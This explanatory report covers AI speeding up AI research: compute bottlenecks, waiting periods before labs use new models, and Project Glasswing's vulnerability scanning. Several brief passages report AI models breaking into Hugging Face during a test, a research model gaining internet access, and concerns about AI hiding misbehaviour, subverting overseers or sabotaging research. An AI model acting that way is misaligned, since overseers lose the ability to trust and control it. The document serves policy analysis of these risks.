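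A lab that has doubled its speed once might not double it again. Progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people only if each improvement made the next one sufficiently easier. Cunningham and colleagues break this loop into three links, and multiply their strengths:

return to research × research gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last term at about 6.5, which means a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the capabilities index. The middle term must then be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7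 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

The actual gain in researchers' productivity seems to have been lower than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model that Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If AI went from being no help to making researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity rose about 9% per point. At 15% per point, it would have risen roughly tenfold.

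The 9% rate is an average, so the recent rate could be above the threshold. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the recent rate would be about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues, who published before METR's assessment, think the rate has been rising. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a gain in coding speeds up only part of research.

### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers also need computing power to test ideas. Chips take time to make and install, so a lab could soon have a million AI researchers waiting for a turn on the same machines. How badly this would slow them depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

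Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let Y be research output, K the computing power for experiments and L research labour, whether by people or AI. If K and L have equal weights, then

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a lab that minimizes costs will raise its computing power per researcher by σ%.

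Suppose K and L both start at 1, so Y is also 1, and AI then increases L while K stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2 ÷ (1 + 1/L), so Y can't go above 2 however large L becomes. For any σ below 1, the cap is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), or 2⁴ = 16 when σ is 0.8. When σ is 1, the function becomes Y = √(K × L) and there is no cap.

| Research labour, L | Output if σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
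|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 330 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no cap | no cap |

With four times the labour, output roughly doubles whichever column is right. The columns differ greatly only once AI multiplies research labour by 100 or more. A lab whose researchers were four times as productive and whose models improved twice as fast would therefore have learned almost nothing about how far the speed-up could go. This is a reason not to be too comforted or too alarmed by METR's observation, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

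Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other, from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs bought much more of it per researcher. From this they estimated σ at 2.58. If σ is that high, AI labour could easily replace computing power.

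Their other specification, which assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, produced the opposite result. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even though computing power became cheaper. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

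The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume that every lab used a third as much computing power for research as for training, every year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second result could be badly wrong if it changed over time.

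Whitfill and Wu also outline the main reply to the bottleneck argument, which is that better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. However, in their model a one-off gain of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu refer readers to a summary of this debate by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought.

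Ideas also get harder to find as a field advances. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, explosive growth is possible as long as this happens slowly enough. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if each advance makes the next proportional advance easier. Human researchers could then eventually have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. But a lab could change the world without explosive growth in their strict sense. If σ were 0.8, a lab with a thousand times the labour would do about eight years of research in the first year.

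More recent work has not produced a better estimate of σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, leaving aside computing bottlenecks. It treats research as a set of tasks that depend on one another, so the tasks that only people can do delay the rest. Making AI cheaper to run gives a lab more labour for tasks that AI can already do, while making it more capable also reduces the number of tasks left to people.

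*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. This is the case where σ is 1, with slightly unequal weights. Tadepalli argues that as AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting the growth in computing power for experiments would reduce AI's share of the speed-up from 80% to less than half. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the speed-up, but that conclusion does not cover computing power for experiments.

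If Tadepalli is right, part of the feedback loop runs outside the lab. Better AI gives the company a reason and the revenue to buy more chips, but other companies have to make them, and someone has to build data centres and supply the electricity. This work is subject to ordinary frictions such as local opposition, which Cunningham and colleagues note led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

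### Training runs and other waiting

Labs also have to wait for training runs to finish. Suppose a lab spends eight months on research for each new model and four months training it. If AI did all the research instantly, each model would still take four months, so the lab could produce models at most three times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

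Better algorithms can shorten the wait. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, the four-month run would take about six weeks after a year. But labs tend to want a better model, so they may use the saving for a larger effective training run instead. Some improvements also help mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. If this pattern holds, researchers who run quick experiments on small models will miss some of the best ideas, and research labour will be a worse substitute for computing power.

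### Lambert's case for brakes

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, argues that AI research is poorly suited to a runaway feedback loop. Lambert accepts that AI will get very good at making code run faster and at other goals with a clear score, but says much of the progress comes from looking through data, building intuitions, and committing to a large training run on a hunch. While working on a model called Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues found that a small set of examples for teaching it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. They hadn't been aiming for this, so an AI that only pursued a fixed target might not have found it.

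Lambert also doubts that a lab would let AI researchers use billions of dollars' worth of scarce computing power as they liked, because managers would rather use it on improvements they already know will work. Rising test scores are also less impressive than they look, because labs pay for training data that closely resembles the tests.

Anthropic replies that great ideas are rare and most progress is incremental. It says researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude does this work well. The company repeatedly gives its models code for training a small AI and asks them to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. These are large speedups, but Lambert already expected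 AI to do well at this kind of task.

In a more relevant experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

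Anthropic has also tested research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real work when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what to do next without showing them what had happened afterwards. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for the best model from November 2025 was 51%. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

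Lambert still seems right about judgement, and Epoch AI's finding that models struggle to pick out the key results of their own work supports this. The prediction that AI would not clearly accelerate progress now looks less accurate. If METR is right, progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed while people were still choosing the direction. Lambert could fairly object that METR measured this with test scores. But even if AI never develops good judgement, one researcher with good judgement can now direct far more work than before.

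### Reed's argument that research needs the world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) grants that labs may fully automate AI research but doubts that general superintelligence would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that an AI improving itself inside a data centre could check its progress only against tests, so its scores might rise sharply while its ability to run a company or cure a disease hardly changed.

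The argument starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programming is unusual because the internet is full of actual programs, while for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Training an AI on these is like trying to learn chess from commentary without seeing any games. For example, Reed says Claude writes good strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't a great player.

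Reed also doesn't think simulation could fill the gap, because the AI would need a way to tell whether the simulation was accurate. Even in programming, where checking is easy, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. Some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them.

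The AI Futures Project's point about self-driving cars, that future AI may need much less data, is a good reply here too. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, so the lab that runs it is hardly cut off from the world. Cunningham and colleagues add that an AI built to improve test scores might discover a far better method of learning, perhaps one that lets it keep learning after release. Progress on tests would then quickly lead to progress on many other tasks.

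Reed anticipates part of this, arguing that better learning methods don't help without data to learn from, and that a lab would need a wide range of real problems to find out which method was best. Conversations with users provide only some of that data, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT about a treatment rarely reports whether the patient recovered. The disagreement is about how much practice an AI would need after leaving the lab. If it needed years in each profession, the speed of adoption would determine how fast AI improved as well as how fast its effects were felt. The delay would be very short if it needed only a few weeks.

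Reed's argument is also least reassuring where AI can check its own work. Inside a data centre, an AI can practise breaking into software by running it and seeing whether the attack succeeds. This practice could make it extremely dangerous even if it couldn't manage a business. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in narrow skills like this, including mathematics and programming, than across a broad range of skills.

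### What a fast explosion would change outside the labs

Many delays would remain even if AI capability rose suddenly. As Anthropic points out, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward a constitutionally scheduled election. Slow adoption in ordinary workplaces would also still delay job losses, though probably by less than now if the new AI were much easier to use.

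A lab that automates its research has already deployed AI, so it can face risks even on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risk comes from deploying AI, not from developing it. Their view is persuasive for an AI that sits unused on a lab's computers. An AI that automates research, however, writes code that the lab relies on and helps to build its own successor, in an organisation with valuable secrets and a great deal of computing power. This can go wrong without any customer buying the AI. The AI Futures Project also expects a lab with superintelligence to use it against the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

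Rapid progress could make small leads much more important. If progress doubled in speed, a four-month lead over a rival would contain as much progress as an eight-month lead did before. Defenders would benefit only if the leading lab shared its models with them in time. Chan and colleagues worry that safety research may speed up less than capability research, because safety is harder to measure. For example, an AI that hid its misbehaviour would look safer than it was.

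They also describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more code and experiments for fewer people to check, or narrow it by providing better tools for checking. They propose 14 measures to help show which is happening, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how often it tries to subvert the people in charge of it. Most of this information exists only inside AI companies, so Chan and colleagues want governments to set up ways for companies to report some of it confidentially.

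## Waiting periods before a new model is used in research

Frontier labs normally start using their own models with little delay, but a lab or a government could create an adoption lag on purpose by making researchers wait before they use each new model. Anthropic announced a short wait like this in November 2026, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a longer one.

### Amodei's plan

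In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier labs. Labs would have to assess the risks of each new model, submit it to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

The law would also make labs wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their own successors without any human involvement or understanding, but he opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable".

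Anthropic is taking two steps without waiting for a law. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text and other data. Smaller-scale research continues. In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on AI capabilities. Safety researchers can use the model from the first day.

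### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, both times because of specific dangers. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. Its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and an unreleased model called Astra showed signs of reaching the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it was preparing to deploy, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

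The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Competition did not prevent these pauses. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic first responded that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several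 weeks. So labs will stop briefly after an alarming incident, but these pauses are weak evidence that they would accept a regular delay when nothing had gone wrong.

### What one wait costs

A lab that has to wait doesn't stop its research. It carries on with the old model, so it loses only the extra progress that the new one would have made possible. As an illustration, let w be the length of the wait in days, and let g be how many times as fast research goes with the new model as with the old one. In w days, the lab makes as much progress as it would have made in w ÷ g days with the new model. The loss, in days of progress at the new pace, is therefore

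w × (1 − 1/g).

The table uses Anthropic's 14 days and the midpoint of Amodei's proposed range, 75 days.

| Research speed with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 3 days | 17 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days | 50 days |

A fixed wait therefore matters most when the new model is a large advance. At present, even a 1.3-fold speedup in research may be too high an estimate for a single model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from METR's findings that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Two models that each made research 1.3 times as fast would account for all of that. Anthropic's wait probably sets its research back by less than three days per model now, but the setback would grow if AI began to improve its own successors rapidly. This fits Amodei's description of the wait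 as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that limits the chain reaction.

The total time lost also depends on how many models have to wait. Suppose a series of models eventually makes research nine times as fast, and each model has to wait 75 days. If a single model delivers the whole gain, the lab loses 67 days. It loses 100 days if two models each triple the speed, and 144 days if the gain comes in eight smaller steps.

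Amodei's proposed law applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a lab might avoid the wait by giving its researchers a series of modest upgrades. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a proposal by annawang (2026) on the web forum LessWrong, would close this gap by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait. Small improvements would then add up and eventually trigger the rule.

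### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of these measures using its model of how AI research might accelerate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Waiting periods before research use would cause a longer delay if labs maintained them throughout the acceleration. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence.

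| Wait before each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The pretraining figure is low mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep looking for better algorithms, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Stopping all of Anthropic's AI research for six weeks would have set it back about six weeks. The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to every new model.

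However, the estimate of 2 to 3 days may be too low. Under the simple formula above, getting a model six weeks late sets research back about 10 days if the model would have made research 1.3 times as fast. For the setback to be 2.5 days, the model would have to speed up research by only about 6%, or the lab would have to make up most of the lost time in other ways. Lifland also thinks the estimate is slightly low. But even a 10-day setback would be small compared with the six-week delay.

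The estimates for waiting periods depend on a similar assumption, that researchers keep using the best model that has completed its wait. Gould and Bostock point out that this model is only slightly behind the newest one. The total delay can still be longer than a single wait because the losses add up. For example, if six models in a row each made research 1.5 times as fast, the formula gives a total delay of 120 days for 60-day waits and 28 days for 14-day waits. Many other combinations would give similar totals, so this only checks that the simulated delays are a plausible size.

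Lifland calls one of the assumptions generous. The estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait is based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A law that began a year later, or covered only major models, would achieve less. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, so by its forecast, a law passed at the end of that year could be too late to delay that arrival. The figures are also medians of wide ranges from a group that expects unusually fast progress.

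Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. At that rate, a full year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The true number is probably higher, because the estimated delay per day of waiting falls from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 days for a 60-day wait.

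*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a much longer wait, perhaps nine months after a model finishes training. Another option is to limit the computing power a lab may use for capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a cap of 15% of the lab's computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In one of the paper's examples, a lab currently uses 64%.

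In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), two AI Futures Project researchers, posting as elifland and romeo, judge that capping the compute used for AI R&D is about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. Ideally, they would use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period becomes more useful as AI does more of the research.

### Time for testing and for defenders

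Waiting also gives a lab time to discover that a model is dangerous before it starts writing code for its successor, a benefit these estimates leave out. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note that a wait also delays when an AI could sabotage AI research or train the next model to share its aims. Two weeks of testing could therefore be valuable even if the lab lost only three days of progress.

Some faults take longer to find because they appear only when many copies of a model work together, or when one copy works on a long task or remembers earlier work. For this reason, annawang would start with a minimum wait of 10 days and might raise it to 90. The lab would first send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model, so that the lab could not test one version and use another. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version, for example to counter an AI that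 was already causing damage.

Defenders outside the lab would also gain time, because new capabilities would arrive further apart. Anthropic's wait restricts only capabilities research, so the company can still give people who protect software access to the new model.

Delay doesn't help much if nobody uses the time well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that extra safety research may matter more than slower progress. In Gan's economic model, moving some of a lab's computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Of the rules Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research, the best reduced the chance by less than one more percentage point. The result depends on the assumed returns to safety research, but it undercuts the idea that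 delay is valuable in itself.

### Rivals that keep going

A lab that waits before using a new model in research may be overtaken by one that doesn't. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

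Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was 93 days behind the closed frontier in December. A 60-day rule that delayed American labs by 126 days and Chinese labs by none could erase that lead, and defenders would also lose their head start.

But Chinese labs would probably slow down as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones, and may steal algorithms or whole models. If the American models were less advanced, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This would reduce the loss, although nobody knows by how much.

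Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's lead of a few months over China matters less than its roughly ninefold advantage in computing power for AI. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a leading Chinese one. Parrack estimates that this would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. American labs could also use the extra time to protect their models from theft, and might avoid some forced stoppages. Failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

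Parrack's case is strong for waits of a few weeks or months, provided America keeps its lead in chips. It is weaker for the many years of slowdown that the AI Futures Project thinks safety requires. The project says a slowdown that long would probably need an agreement with China.

Some critics think Anthropic should do much more even if its competitors do nothing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits for six generations of models would gain only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. If research continued and each generation tripled its speed, the formula above gives 56 days. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same. Amodei answers that a successful lab can draw others into safer practices by example, because job candidates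 and customers notice. That might persuade other labs to adopt a 14-day wait, but a longer one would set them back more.

### Who would set and enforce the wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledged that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or promoting rules that serve its own interests. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

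The waiting period is poorly suited to protecting a leading company, because Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier. A company that was still catching up could use its new models immediately. It is easier to argue that compulsory testing and risk assessments protect leaders, because large companies can afford them more easily. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses the passages where he says this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Karpf's concern applies more directly to the 14-day wait, whose length Anthropic chose for itself, though an agency could lengthen it under the proposed law.

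Such an agency would also need to know whether labs were obeying, because a lab could break the rule by running its new model on computers that no inspector was watching. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a waiting rule requires outside auditors to check how a lab uses its computing power.

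## Project Glasswing: software defenders get a model first

A waiting period slows research inside a lab. A lab can also give defenders a head start by letting them use a dangerous model while withholding it from the public. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with a model that was unusually good at breaking into software.

Giving defenders a model first suits software well because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws. A model that finds a flaw in a web browser is as useful to the browser's developer as to an attacker.

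Toner's "adaptation buffer" is a broader version of this argument. Much of the work Toner would do in that time needs no AI. It includes teaching the people who run power grids what to expect and planning how an economy would recover from a large attack. Using the newest model to defend against older ones, which Toner expects to work "to some extent in some cases", is only one part of the plan.

Defenders don't control how long the buffer lasts. It ends when a rival releases a similar model without good safeguards, or when an open-weight model catches up. Toner accepts that it might be too short, or that infrastructure companies might find it too hard to change their security practices in time. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes already available models much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer.

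### What Claude Mythos Preview could do, and who got it

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. According to the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

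One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Combining flaws like this used to require an expert, because each flaw may be nearly harmless on its own.

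Outside tests also showed that the model was a large advance. It was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes one AISI simulation, a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every 4.7 months, and puts Mythos Preview well above that trend.

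The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, bringing the total to about 50. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 6 October, it announced that members would move into a wider access programme for security professionals.

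Two hundred partners are a small fraction of the "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expects will need such tools. But Anthropic chose partners whose code many others rely on, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a small hospital benefits too, provided it installs the update. Microsoft's fixes don't cover the hospital's custom software, such as a program a local contractor wrote for it ten years ago.

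### A head start of about six months

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview almost immediately. In April, AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability from these two closed models. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* reports that they performed at about the same level in AISI's tests. OpenAI also withheld GPT-5.5-Cyber, its version for security work, from the general public. Defenders' head start therefore depended partly on a decision by Anthropic's main competitor.

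Open-weight models took longer to catch up. In April, Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor told Platformer that defenders had "something like six months" before those models did (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

Stamos seems to have been about right. Counted from early April, the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured would end between August and November. The best open model that AISI tested in July, GLM-5.2, was only about as good at short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI later judged Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, comparable to Claude Mythos 5, released in June. If Mythos 5 was at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the head start was over by October, six months after the launch. Partners who had used the model for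 several weeks before the announcement had a slightly longer head start, and organisations that joined in June had about four months.

### From a suspected flaw to a released fix

Anthropic itself has also scanned open-source software for flaws. Anyone can read and reuse this code, and volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the flaws through each step of handling them.

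Claude first reads or runs the code and lists candidates, which are crashes or suspected vulnerabilities. Anthropic passes some of these to six outside security firms. The firms try to reproduce each problem, decide whether it is real and how serious it is, and write a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers have asked for that. The maintainers then have to understand the report, design a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it.

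By convention, the software industry publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first, so that users have time to update. Until then, Anthropic publishes only a hash, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. Once the description is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic wrote the description when it said it did.

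| Anthropic's open-source scanning | By 22 May | By 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Coopersmith (2026) points out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that the reported flaws Anthropic calls "disclosed" have been disclosed to the maintainers, not to the public.

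Most candidates have not got past the first step. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376, or about one in six, and had confirmed 94% of those as real. That percentage is little guide to the accuracy of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent directly, which make up almost two thirds of all reports. It also somewhat overstates the model's performance. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "real" includes flaws that somebody had already reported and ones that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The same page explains that the total number of reports fell from October to November because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the count.

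### The 10,000 flaws and the 97 patches

Press coverage in May often combined two separate counts. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reported that only 97 of more than 10,000 critical flaws across 1,000 open-source projects had patches, which would mean that fewer than 1% had been fixed.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that about 50 partner organisations, mostly checking their own software, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

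The 97 patches fix flaws of every severity that Anthropic found in its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidate flaws as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that rating for 1,094 (62%). Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. As of May, maintainers had patched 6% of all reported open-source flaws and 14% of the serious ones.

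### Why an early patch rate looks low

Even 14% understated maintainers' progress, because many of the reports were new. If maintainers fixed every flaw exactly 60 days after hearing about it, a programme that had been sending reports for 59 days would have a patch rate of zero. Anthropic gave this as one reason for the low figure in May. It also said that it was probably missing some patches, since maintainers often fix flaws without announcing it, and that the security system was overloaded.

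By November the first of these reasons had become much weaker, because maintainers had had more than five months to deal with the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. If all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, maintainers would have fixed 39% of them. Some patches must have gone to later reports, so the true share is probably lower, unless Anthropic has missed many patches or has since removed many of the early reports as duplicates. The head start had ended by then, and most of the open-source flaws reported in its first weeks were apparently still unfixed.

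Anthropic also said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. This is hard to reconcile with 75 patches for 530 reports unless nearly all the reports were very recent, or the average covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. If it covers only fixed flaws, it leaves out the slow cases, which are the ones an attacker would want.

### Schneier's doubts

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, was sceptical from the start, calling the launch "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) found it weird that almost nothing had a patch, suspected "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding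 vulnerabilities.

The delay between reporting a flaw and patching it explains much of what puzzled Schneier about the May figures. His claim about other models would have been wrong in early April, judging by AISI's tests, but GPT-5.5 had caught up by the time he made it in June. Anthropic itself says many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

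His complaint about transparency has held up better. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's own detailed ledger about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger showed 202. Timing may explain some of the gap, because the ledger reveals details only when the disclosure period ends, but Garrity could not reconcile the totals.

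Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more worrying for anyone deciding what to fix first. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may have reasons to play down a flaw, such as embarrassment or lack of time, but they also know which parts of their code an attacker can reach. Garrity also cites curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, where Mythos reported five flaws. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

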